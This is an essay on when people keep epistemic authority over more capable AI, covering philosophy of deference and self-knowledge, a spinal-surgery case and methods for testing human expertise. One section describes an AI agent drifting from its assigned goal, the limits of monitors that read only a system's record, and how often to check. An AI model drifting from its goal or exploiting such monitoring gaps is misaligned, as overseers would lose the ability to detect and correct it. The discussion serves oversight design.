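# Where humans keep epistemic authority over far more capable AI systems

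## Epistemic authority and why AI capability puts it in question

By late 2026 AI systems were ahead of human experts on some very hard factual questions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs and confirmed a day later that all the steps were valid. In October, Microsoft researchers had reported that an AI tool that works through a case step by step, as a doctor does, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases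 (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, Reuters).

The answers to such questions, like whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or whether a patient has a disease, do not depend on who is asking. But a doctor also needs to know how much the treatment hurts, and whether this patient would rather have six clear-headed months or a year under sedation. Someone may also have to judge whether sparing a family distress matters more than telling them the truth. An AI system that knows far more medicine than any doctor may still have to ask a person about these things.

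Some of that dependence is temporary, as when the system has not seen the patient's notes or nobody has recorded what the patient chose last time. Some of it may last, because the person's answer rests on something that greater capability cannot replace. People who design or judge human oversight of AI need to tell the two apart, because a safeguard that relies on a person's answer is only as reliable as that person's grounds for giving it.

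### Authority on a question

A person has epistemic authority on a question when they are so much better placed to answer it that others have reason to rely on their answer. For example, someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time (Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*).

Authority also depends on the subject. A virologist is an authority for a plumber on how a virus spreads, but the plumber is the authority on why the virologist's boiler keeps losing pressure. Authority can lapse, too. A doctor with a fine record is no longer someone to rely on after prescribing 4,000 pills a day.

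Jäger adds that authority is relative to what the inquirer hopes to gain, which may be knowledge or understanding. The Riemann proof separates the two unusually sharply, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have learned very little about why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) recounts that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

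Authority also doesn't require expertise. A caller who reports that the sun is shining where they are has authority on that point without knowing any meteorology. Jäger calls this a "purely positional advantage", and people seem to have the same advantage in much of what they know about their own lives. A satellite image would end the caller's advantage, but it is much harder to say whether anything could end a person's advantage in reporting their own headache.

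Some philosophers count a person as an authority whenever others believe that person is better placed to know. Jäger also sets out definitions that require this belief to be true. That requirement is worth keeping for AI, because users can trust a system that is no better placed than they are, and can ignore one that is better placed.

### The right to decide

Decision authority is the right to decide a matter, whether or not one knows best. A surgeon may know far better than the patient what an operation would achieve, but an adult patient who understands the choice can still refuse it. Even if the refusal is foolish, the surgeon has no right to operate.

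Sometimes the right to decide depends on knowledge. In Jäger's example, the head of a fire department holds command because of superior knowledge about fires and rescue. A machine that knew much more about fires would weaken the case for that person's command. It would not weaken a patient's right to refuse treatment, which doesn't depend on knowing more medicine. Arguments for human control of AI often blur the distinction between having the right to decide and knowing more. People may be entitled to decide a question even when they know less about it than the machine, but that entitlement is no reason to think their answer is correct.

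### Authority about one's own mind

If someone says "I believe it's raining", replying "no, it isn't" is ordinary disagreement, but replying "no, you don't" is peculiar. The second reply is peculiar because we presume that a person's sincere statement about their own present state of mind is true. This presumption is called first-person authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes one view, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, that the presumption comes from social and linguistic practice and not from any better position to know. If practice is its only basis, first-person authority is closer to a courtesy than to knowledge. If a machine could read people's states more accurately than they did, we could keep extending that courtesy but would no longer have a reason to rely on it for the truth.

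Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own mind that is more secure than anyone else's, or that nobody else can use. Most philosophers accept that people have privileged access in both senses, in some form, though few if any now think people are infallible about all their mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who trusts her mother but comes to believe she doesn't because a mistaken therapist tells her so. It seems a machine could match the security of self-knowledge. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that people know themselves better than others do only in degree, because they are always present to observe their own behaviour, and a device that was also always present might catch up. But if access is exclusive, so that a person can find out whether their tooth aches by a method nobody else can use, sensors and data give an outsider more evidence but never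 that method. An exclusive method may still be a poor one, and philosophers disagree widely about how this one works.

### How far to defer to a better source

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that when an authority is better placed than a person to judge a question, the fact that the authority has a belief about it replaces the person's own reasons rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this view preemptionism. Its main support is a track-record argument that goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Because the authority is right more often, someone who always follows it will make only its mistakes and will do better than someone who sometimes overrides it.

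A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If an authority is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson on 60%, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 42 out of 100 questions. The authority will be right on about 36 of those. A layperson who follows their own view in a random half of the disagreements will get about 75 answers right, instead of the 90 they would get by always deferring.

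But a layperson doesn't have to override the authority at random. One who weighs both verdicts by their track records will side with the authority every time, with about 86% confidence when the two disagree and about 93% when they agree. This loses no accuracy compared with always deferring. And when the layperson has very strong evidence on a particular question, that evidence can outweigh the authority's verdict. So the track-record argument counts against careless overriding, but it doesn't show that people should disregard their own reasons.

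Critics of preemptionism also point out that authorities are not omniscient. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher J. M. Bocheński, who carefully worked out a route at 9,500 feet as a trainee pilot. The flight instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called the plan nonsense, told Bocheński to fly at 5,500 feet through different points, gave no reason and left. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor may already have known everything Bocheński had taken into account, or may never have considered it.

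Two defenders of preemptionism, Constantin and Grundmann, reply that an authority will generally have considered a layperson's reasons already. They make an exception for cases where the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's. For example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question is then no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority in the same way if the layperson saw the comet. Jäger's argument is stronger, but the two sides agree that the layperson should not set aside what they see, and that point is more useful for thinking about human authority over AI. If privileged access is real, much the same applies to a person who feels a headache.

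Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that people who grow up among fanatics will choose fanatics as their authorities, and preemptionism then gives them no way out. Jäger replies that fanatics are not in fact better placed epistemically, so they were never authorities under a definition that requires real superiority. This defends the definition but does little to help people inside the community, who cannot tell that the fanatics lack this superiority.

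Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's belief also harms understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see where they went wrong, but a pupil whose only remaining reason is "the teacher believes it" cannot do so. Moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for it, raises the same worry. Even so, several critics, including Jäger, accept full replacement in some circumstances, for instance when the layperson is clueless and the authority has a very reliable record.

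Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI and argues that the objections are stronger there. A system with an impressive record can look infallible, so users assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. Human experts hesitate or make mistakes that colleagues can recognise, and Lange holds that AI systems lack these signs of failure. A doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system may not know which features drove its output, and so gives up their own grounds for a diagnosis without gaining new ones. Lange's description fits an image classifier better than a 2026 language model, which can express doubt and write out its reasoning, although that reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer.

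Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which an AI system's output is one reason that the user weighs together with others. As a working rule, the user defers by default, but withholds or revisits deference in these situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable;
- evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
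- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to Zagzebski's than its name suggests, since a user who meets none of these situations defers. Lange also uses it to argue for human oversight without relying on moral or political values, because someone has to notice the exceptions. That argument holds only as far as people can notice them. The exception for independent reasons matters most here, and it is hard to apply because the user must guess what the system has left out. A doctor's suspicion that the software has overlooked a drug interaction is a fair reason to doubt a program that was given one X-ray, but a weak reason to doubt a system that has processed the patient's whole file. As systems gain records, sensors and past conversations, the exception shrinks towards what a person can know but a system cannot learn from more data.

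### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that AI systems can have epistemic authority. In one tradition, an authority must hold beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues instead that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions, so accuracy alone does not oblige anyone to rely on them. It adds that a person who successfully makes such a system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

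Lange replies that some AI systems already serve as authorities so plainly that the belief requirement must be wrong. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that they do. A stronger answer starts from Jäger's point that authority depends on what the inquirer wants. Someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true has excellent reason to rely on the machine-checked proof, whatever happened inside Claude, but the proof has so far done little for someone who wants to understand why it is true. If AI systems do lack understanding, that limits what they can be authorities for but leaves their authority on many matters of fact intact.

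The same case is a problem for the hybrid proposal, because when the human partner can neither follow the proof nor improve on it, the machine supplies nearly all of the hybrid's advantage. Jäger suggests that the authority of instruments and theories derives from the people who produce them. This is a natural view of a thermometer, but it is strained when applied to a system whose makers could not have found the answer themselves. Withholding the title of authority from machines also does not improve human judgment, such as that of a physician who is less than half as accurate as the software.

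### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, sometimes called "amplified oversight", covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. An overseer might ask one system to criticise another's answer, listen to two systems debate, or check a small piece of a large job. These methods let people judge more work, but they usually still depend at some point on a human answer that nothing further checks. If a person gives that answer on a question where the AI is more accurate, oversight adds errors, and training on those answers passes the errors on to the system. Designers who remove the person from a question that only the person can answer lose the answer that the system's output should match.

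Proof checkers could check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so nobody had to read them. People only had to read the statement of the theorem in Lean and judge whether it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, a far smaller job and one within a mathematician's competence. A patient deciding whether pain relief is worth a fogged mind has no proof checker to take over most of the work. Whoever designs oversight for that decision has to settle whether the patient's word is the reference answer, against which other answers count as right or wrong, or one fallible report among several.

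## Splitting a question into parts and testing who can answer each

A woman has had back pain for six years. Her surgeon has offered an operation, and she asks an AI system that is far better at medicine than any doctor whether she should have it. Nobody is the authority on that whole question, because it combines questions about her spine, her feelings, her priorities, her family's savings and her permission. The system may be the best judge of some of these and have no authority on others. Designing oversight therefore starts with splitting the question until each part calls for one kind of answer, and then asking why a person's answer to that part should count.

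### Four reasons why a person's answer counts

A person's answer can count for four quite different reasons, and growing AI capability weakens some of them much more than others:

- The person holds information that the AI lacks.
- Researchers validated the AI's method against people's own reports.
- The person's sincere judgment partly makes the answer true.
- The person is entitled to decide.

Missing information is probably the most common reason and certainly the least likely to last. The woman remembers that last time she gave up her physiotherapy exercises after two weeks, but nobody wrote that down. A cleverer system might infer it from her missed appointments, and a system with access to her phone's motion data could look it up. Better reasoning alone helps only if the data contain some trace of the answer, but more capable systems usually get more data too.

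The need to validate readings against people's reports lasts longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans with what people said they felt. After that, a capable system might detect one patient's careless report, so patients need to be asked less often. But if its readings contradicted what nearly everyone said about which states hurt, it is hard to see what could show that the system was right, since only the match with reports made them readings of pain.

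Some judgments help to create the fact they describe. If the woman thinks it over for a week and concludes "I'm going to have the operation", she has formed an intention rather than discovered one she already had. The philosopher Sarah Paul argues that deciding to do something normally suffices for intending to do it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Crispin Wright holds that people's judgments about their own intentions help to settle what those intentions are. An AI might forecast her decision very accurately, but before she decides there is no intention for it to detect. This argument doesn't cover surgical risk or, on most views, pain. It also allows exceptions, because deciding only normally suffices for intending. If someone has already booked and cancelled four operations, an AI that knows this has grounds to doubt that they intend to have the fifth.

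An AI system's greater capability does not affect the woman's right to decide. She could lose that right if the law changed or if she were no longer of sound mind, and she could hand the decision to somebody else.

A person's answer can matter for several of these reasons at once, and designers who notice only one may remove the person too early. A hospital might ask patients what they want because its system has no record of their preferences, then stop asking when the records improve. The patients were also entitled to decide, but nobody had recorded that as a reason for asking.

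### One operation, six questions

The woman's question splits into at least six, which call for different people and different treatment of the AI's answer.

| Question | Whose answer counts | Why | What a better AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the operation to succeed? | The AI's, using facts from her | She holds some missing information | Her contribution shrinks |
| How much does her back hurt now? | Hers | Measures of pain rest on people's reports | The AI may catch a careless report |
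| Is she likely to regret it? | The AI's as a forecast, hers afterwards as the reference answer | Measures of regret rest on people's reports | The forecast improves |
| Is less pain worth the risk? | Hers | Her judgment partly settles it, and she is entitled to decide | She gets better figures |
| Should the family's savings pay for it? | Hers and her partner's | Both are entitled to decide | They get a better budget |
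| Does she consent? | Hers | She is entitled to decide | Nothing |

Even today's machines have a better claim than doctors to judge an operation's chance of success. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* found several studies in which surgeons consistently overestimated function, pain relief and satisfaction after spinal and other operations. In *Algorithm Versus Expert* (2024), a statistical model beat surgeons at predicting improvement after surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist. The surgeons had met the patients, but the model had questionnaires in which patients rated their own symptoms, which surgeons don't routinely collect. Those ratings may explain some of the model's advantage.

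Forecasts of back surgery outcomes are still rough. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* (Berg, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used records of 66,671 operations in Norway, Sweden and Denmark for a narrowed spinal canal. Its models predicted disability a year later from 16 facts known before surgery, and explained only about 26% to 33% of the variation between patients. The typical error was 12 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, which is large given that the Norwegian patients started at about 40 and the researchers counted 22 as acceptable. A more flexible machine-learning model did about as well as ordinary regression, which suggests that the 16 facts, not the method of combining them, limited the predictions. Some of the unexplained variation may be chance, but some may come from things the woman could report, such as the abandoned exercises.

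She also has a say in what success means. Berg and colleagues measured the outcome with questionnaires that patients filled in, and an acceptable score may not be what she wants. If she mainly wants to sit through a three-hour train journey to see her daughter, the AI should forecast whether she will be able to.

Regret raises the same problem more sharply, because how many patients report it depends on how it is measured. *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction* reports that 46 of 112 patients (41%) had no regret on a multi-item scale, while 70 of 111 (63%) had none on a single question. In a Canadian survey, *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* (2025), 84% of respondents had some regret about their most difficult care decision, but only 50% had it at a level the researchers called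 important. An AI could become excellent at predicting any of these scores, but someone first has to choose which kind of regret matters. The woman may care about lasting bitterness and not at all about a passing doubt.

Suppose the AI tells a patient that an operation has a 60% chance of reducing her pain to a level she could live with and a 2% chance of causing permanent nerve damage. Estimating those probabilities is the AI's part of the question. She may have decided years ago whether that chance of relief is worth that risk, in which case the AI might learn her answer from her past choices. If she has never faced such a choice, there may be no answer for the AI to learn until she makes up her mind.

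The savings are different if she and her partner own them jointly. Her sincere conviction that the operation is worth the money settles only her own view, and her partner may disagree. An AI that treats the patient as the authority on everything non-medical would miss this. The AI should tell both of them the likely cost and leave the choice to them.

Only the patient can consent to her treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, a 2015 case, the UK Supreme Court held that an adult of sound mind may choose among the available treatments or refuse them all, and that doctors need her consent before they treat her. According to the summary published by The National Archives (2015), doctors must also take reasonable care to make her aware of material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in her position would probably think significant. The court did not leave that standard to medical opinion,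 because disclosure would then vary with how much respect individual doctors thought they owed their patients. The barrister Nigel Poole (2016) writes in *A common law right to autonomy of treatment* that the surgeon advises and the patient decides. If an AI discovers more risks, the surgeon has more to tell the patient, but still needs her consent to operate, even if the AI can predict perfectly that she will give it.

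### When a system's own record cannot settle the answer

Missing information can defeat a system however intelligent it is, and there is a short proof of this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, ask how anyone can tell whether an AI agent is still pursuing the goal that people gave it. They use "anchor" for any point where reference information or a human-authorised standard enters the system from outside. A designer, they argue, should settle three questions in this order:

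1. What reference does the judgment need, and can the system's own record supply it?
2. Who checks the system, and how often?
3. Who may set or revise the goal, and who signs off?

The proof uses two runs of a system that leave exactly the same record, including every input, output and log. The system keeps to its goal in one run and drifts from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must return the same verdict on both runs, so one verdict is wrong. Adding more monitors of the same record, or making them larger or more capable, doesn't help. For example, a coding agent may have to update a service that it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service whose responses look the same, nothing in the agent's record would reveal the mistake, but an authenticated identity for the service would.

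Two women might have identical medical files even though one can bear her pain and the other can't. A system that reads only the files must give the same answer for both.

Capability has more bearing on how often to check. If each step of a task is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep this lower bound at or above a target *τ*, a designer can allow at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps between checks, rounded down. With a target of 0.5, that is 13 steps when *p* is 0.95 and 68 when *p* is 0.99, and the limit keeps growing as *p* approaches 1. But one inspection at the start cannot replace these checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm could also decide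 whether any computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

They then sort tasks into five tiers, which can overlap within one job:

- **Mechanically verifiable**, such as checking a proof. People review the specification and the verifier beforehand, and may need almost no checks during the run.
- **Statistically auditable**, such as screening for risk. People compare samples of the output with reliable labels.
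- **Long-chain and open-ended**, such as driving. The system needs spaced checkpoints, checks before irreversible actions, and automatic safeguards where people would react too slowly.
- **Goal-generating**, such as setting a policy aim. The AI advises, and the authorised people or institutions set the goal.
- **Accountability-terminal**, such as a medical sign-off. Where the rules require an answerable person, that person signs last.

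The chance that the woman's operation succeeds is auditable, because a hospital can compare forecasts with results a year later. Her choice between pain and risk sets a goal, and the surgeon's approval is a sign-off. Her consent fits the scheme less well, because she is permitting someone to cut into her body, not taking responsibility for a system's work.

The paper's subtitle calls human judgment a "structural requirement" of autonomous AI, but the proof doesn't establish this because nothing in it refers to people. The missing reference can come from a database, a sensor or a digital certificate. In one of the paper's examples, a citation looks complete but may refer to an article that doesn't exist. A machine can settle this by searching the literature.

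The claim about humans rests on a separate premise. Li and colleagues consider only systems that serve human purposes, and they define the goal as whatever standard an authorised person or institution sets. Human authority over the goal then follows almost by definition. The premise is reasonable, but it is about who may decide rather than who knows more.

The proof also has a narrow scope. Designers must show that indistinguishable pairs can actually occur in their own system, and even then the proof rules out only a perfect monitor. A monitor that fails on one run in a million would not meet that standard, though most hospitals would gladly use it.

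### Testing whether people add information

When two cases look identical to an AI, a person may not be able to tell them apart either. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a statistical test of whether a person can.

Comparing accuracy is not enough to show whether an expert has information that an algorithm lacks. Suppose a surgeon sees both a patient's scan and how the patient walks but combines them crudely, while an algorithm sees only the scan and uses it perfectly. The algorithm may be more accurate on average, but the surgeon's forecast still contains information about the walk that no algorithm limited to the scan could have. The test checks whether experts' predictions still track outcomes among cases where the algorithm's inputs are the same. If they do, that is evidence against the hypothesis that predictions and outcomes are independent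 given those inputs.

To run the test, an analyst pairs cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two expert predictions. The analyst then measures the error of the shuffled predictions and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. If the experts add nothing to the inputs, swapping should make no difference on average. If the real predictions are more accurate than almost all the shuffled sets, the experts are using information that isn't in the inputs.

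Suppose a hospital finds eight pairs of back patients whose files look identical to its AI. In each pair, one patient recovered and the other did not. Surgeons who had met the patients predicted beforehand which of the two would do better, and they were right about seven pairs. If they were guessing, all 256 possible patterns of right and wrong answers would be equally likely. Eight of those patterns have seven pairs right and one has all eight, so the probability of getting at least seven right by guessing is 9/256, or about 0.035. (The published test settles ties by a coin toss, which would give 5/256, or about 0.020.) If the surgeons had been right about only six pairs, the probability of doing at least as well by guessing would be 37/256, or about 0.145, and the hospital would have little evidence that they could do better than guess.

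Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whom to admit, and the study compared their decisions with a standard risk score based on nine facts about each patient. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was correct 60% of the time. It caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors caught 99%. Although a hospital might let the score decide based on those figures, swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts would have made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

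The doctors were evidently using information missing from the score, possibly whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A system combining their judgment with the score could therefore do better than the score alone. But the doctors were less accurate than the score overall, so this doesn't justify overruling it whenever they disagree.

### Why a pass may not last

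A pass applies only to the inputs in the test. If the hospital adds blood thinners to the score, much of the doctors' advantage could disappear. A 2026 system can also read far more than nine facts, such as a full medical history and a transcript of the consultation.

People can also lose their advantage when the inputs stay the same. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extended the test to cases that differ but that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. Eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays all predicted a collapse on 148 of 500 images. In that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients while still catching 84% of those whose lung had collapsed.

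These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from how they read the images, not from having met the patients. A better image model could remove that advantage without any new data. The reference answer was also a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured people trained to read images the same way.

The same paper tests whether a richer class of models could make human expertise unnecessary, using photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle. A model built to match a very large family of simple decision trees was right 72% of the time about which teams had succeeded, compared with 67% for the best group of people. People's guesses still added information, but the model worked from 33 summary features, such as the number of people in the picture, while the people saw the whole photograph. A model that could also see the photograph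 would be a much harder test of whether human guesses add anything.

Human advantages can shrink quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on contests between professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. The professionals' lead grew from 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 to 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. It then fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, too small to distinguish from no lead at all. These contests compare accuracy, so the professionals might still add something to the bots' forecasts. Even so, a hospital that tested its surgeons in 2025 should not rely on the result if it has changed its AI since then, and it should repeat the test whenever the model or its inputs change.

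Repeating the test gets harder as the number of inputs grows, because no two patients share a whole medical history. Alur and colleagues suggest treating the AI's own forecast as the only input. The hospital would then pair patients to whom the AI gave the same chance of success, and see whether the surgeons could tell which would recover. It could test the patients' own expectations in the same way. A pass would show that people add something to this particular AI's forecast, but not whether they have extra information or the AI is reading its data badly. People would keep their advantage over a better model with the same inputs only if it came from extra information.

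The method also needs an outcome that the prediction doesn't change. If surgeons operate only on patients they expect to do well, the hospital never learns how the others would have done. Someone must also be able to score the outcome without relying on the answer being tested. This is usually possible for recovery after a year, but not for the woman's present pain, because the obvious thing to check her report against is the report itself.

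## Weighing a person's report of pain, feeling or perception

A hospital can check a patient's pain rating against her face, her pulse or a brain scan. If she rates her pain at seven out of ten and an AI's estimate is three, somebody has to decide which number to act on. The right choice depends partly on how people know their own experiences, since that affects whether an AI with good enough brain data could know them equally well.

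### How people know what they feel

On the acquaintance account, usually associated with Bertrand Russell, people are directly aware of their own sensations. Someone who sees wet pavement infers that it rained last night, but people don't infer their own toothaches from clues. Sensations are also as they seem, so if a tooth seems to hurt, it hurts. An AI with a complete and accurate record of everything happening in a person's brain would still have to infer the toothache, and it could be wrong.

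The account protects less than it seems to. William James objected that knowing a sensation also requires classifying it, for instance as pain or as cold. Some defenders reply that a person can attend to a sensation and think "I'm now having this", where "this" refers to the sensation. That thought can hardly be false, but it is no use to a doctor. A patient who says "burning" or "seven out of ten" has compared the sensation with others and chosen a label, and either step can go wrong. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, reports near-consensus that such errors are possible, though some philosophers hold that the bare thought is infallible.

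Inner-sense accounts treat self-knowledge as more like perception. David Armstrong described a "self-scanning process" that takes a person's mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. The scanner is normally reliable, but it can fail because the link between state and belief is an ordinary causal one. It is limited to one mind only by its wiring, and Armstrong allowed that one person's scanner could in principle be connected to another person's mind. The first person would then be aware of the other's states without inferring them. An AI connected in this way could know about a toothache as directly as the sufferer does, and with a better scanner it could know more.

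Sydney Shoemaker objected that if self-knowledge depended on a scanner, a rational person might lack one. Such a person would see themselves taking aspirin without realizing they were in pain, which Shoemaker thought impossible. The philosopher Kind replied that even if every rational creature must know its own states, it may know them through an inner sense. That reply seems right, and it leaves Armstrong's possibility open. Engineers would still have to find out whether the AI's scanner was detecting pain or, say, fear of pain, and the obvious way is to ask the person.

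If "I'm in pain" has authority only because of a social rule, perfect brain data wouldn't remove that authority, because the rule doesn't depend on who knows more. Expressivists add that "I'm in pain" can come straight from the pain, as a wince does, without any judgment. This would explain why people don't need evidence to say it, but they could still lie about being in pain.

Donald Davidson based the presumption on language. Speakers generally know what they mean by their own words, while listeners have to work it out. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* emphasises that he didn't think this made speakers infallible, and quotes his concession that other people's evidence can overthrow a self-judgment. Davidson was writing about beliefs and meanings, but the point also applies to pain scales. An AI might know everything about a patient's brain and still misjudge what the patient means by "seven".

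Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, makes the strongest claim for the individual. Ludwig holds that nobody else could be in as good a position as you are to say what conscious state you are in, so your sincere report should count for more than other people's. Ludwig allows exceptions for insincere reports and for states that are not currently conscious. For example, a psychiatrist might persuade someone that they have an unconscious wish to kill their father.

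If Ludwig is right, no AI could ever be as well placed as a patient to know about the patient's headache. But Ludwig treats this claim as a fact that needs explaining and doubts that philosophers will find an illuminating explanation, so someone who accepts Armstrong's wiring case has little reason to give that case up. The claim also doesn't show that a patient's report is always correct, because the person best placed to know something can still get it wrong.

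### The calibration argument

A more practical defence of reports starts from how anyone builds a machine to detect pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the underlying problem, which it calls the problem of calibration, to Alvin Goldman. The argument goes like this:

1. Researchers cannot observe another person's pain directly, so they need a sign of it.
2. A pattern of brain activity counts as a sign of pain only because it appeared when people said they were in pain.
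3. All evidence that the pattern is accurate therefore leads back to people's reports.
4. So the measure cannot be more accurate than the reports, and it cannot overrule them.

Goldman's point covers the first three steps, and the neuroscientist Morten Overgaard has defended the conclusion. According to *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege* (Pauen, 2023), Overgaard holds that a method that depends on reports cannot override them.

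The first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Suppose people's ratings of the same pain are typically off by 2 points out of 10, some too high and some too low. If 100 such ratings accompany the same brain pattern and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by 2/√100, or 0.2 points. An estimate based on the pattern can then be much more accurate than a single new rating.

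Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If everyone understates pain by a point, a machine trained on their ratings will understate it too. Averaging also fails for a patient whose brain is unusual, because a pattern of brain activity that accompanies a pain rating of three in most people may accompany a seven in her. So a measure built from reports can show that one person is probably wrong, provided that their brain works like the others'.

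Pauen makes a similar case from the history of thermometers. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot or cold. The instruments soon became far more precise than skin, partly because their makers fixed the scale at two extremes and filled in the values between them. Pauen suggests training a pain measure on stimuli so different that anybody could rank them, and then using it on differences too fine to report. This assumes that the brain's response keeps the same relation to pain between the extremes. Physicists could test such assumptions about temperature with other instruments, but pain researchers would have to rely on other signs that they had also matched to reports.

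Mckilliam explains how a thermometer can correct touch, even though people first relied on touch to validate thermometers. Suppose two buckets of water feel different, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Touch and thermometers agree too often for coincidence, so both must be responding to temperature. If nobody can find anything wrong with this reading, the best explanation is that touch was wrong.

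Mckilliam applies the same method to experience. Researchers start with reports, then look for behaviour and brain processes that accompany them so regularly that a shared mechanism is the best explanation. When a report and the other signs disagree, researchers use what they know about the mechanism to judge between them.

### What can go wrong with one report

A report can be wrong even if the person knows what they feel. Someone may press the wrong button, but repeated trials will average out such errors. Differences in wording are harder to correct, since one person's "brief glimpse" is another's "no experience" and asking the same question again repeats the error. A patient asked about last month's pain is also relying on memory, so ratings made at the time could correct the answer. First-person authority covers only sincere statements, so it doesn't apply to a patient who invents pain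 to obtain opioids.

Measurements can improve on sincere reports of perception too. When each eye sees a different moving pattern, people are aware of one pattern at a time, and their awareness keeps switching between the two. Experimenters usually ask them to report each switch. Pauen describes experiments that instead tracked a reflex in which the eyes follow the pattern the person is aware of. The experimenters considered the reflex more accurate than the reports.

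Anton's syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, is a more drastic case. Patients appear blind but insist that they can see. If a doctor holds out a left hand to shake, patients hold out their right. They describe a tie the doctor isn't wearing and windows the room doesn't have. They have severe damage to the visual cortex, which helps explain why they might make up experiences without knowing it. Pauen concludes that the reports are wrong. The evidence is strong because the failed tests, the brain damage and the generic descriptions all support the same explanation.

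This case counts against Ludwig's recommendation to always give a sincere report more weight. But the patients might be hallucinating, in which case they would be right that they have visual experiences and wrong only about the room. Pauen's answer is to look for brain markers of hallucination, which is a sensible next step. Until someone does, the evidence that the patients can't see the room is stronger than the evidence that they have no visual experiences.

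A person's report can also be more credible than the evidence against it. People who are severely wounded in a very stressful situation may say they feel no pain, although the injury looks agonising. There is good reason to believe them, because mechanisms in the spinal cord can block pain signals before they reach the brain. Pauen concludes that anyone who rejects either the report or the measurement should ideally explain how it went wrong.

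People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing objects that they can locate and even identify. Researchers disagree about why. Some think these people process the objects unconsciously, while others think they have faint conscious vision and don't acknowledge it. An AI could prove that information about an object had reached a person's brain without settling whether the person experienced it.

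Research on mental imagery shows how experiments might settle some of these disputes. When people see a red grid with one eye and a green grid with the other, imagining the green one beforehand makes them more likely to see green first. Mckilliam reports that people who say they have no mental images show almost none of this effect. Their pupils also don't respond when they try to imagine bright things, and frightening stories raise their skin conductance less than other people's. If someone claimed to have vivid images but showed none of these effects, and researchers had ruled out faults in the experiments, that person would probably be mistaken. It is harder to judge someone who shows every effect but denies having images, because their images may be unconscious.

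### How far to trust people about their own experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts people's reports much more generally. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* argues that examining one's own current experience is possible and important, but is "for the most part badly done". Schwitzgebel suspects that people often judge their experience by what they believe about the world. For example, someone who knows that a plate is round may say it looks round even from an angle at which it looks oval. If that is common, people's reports may reflect their beliefs about objects more than their experience of them.

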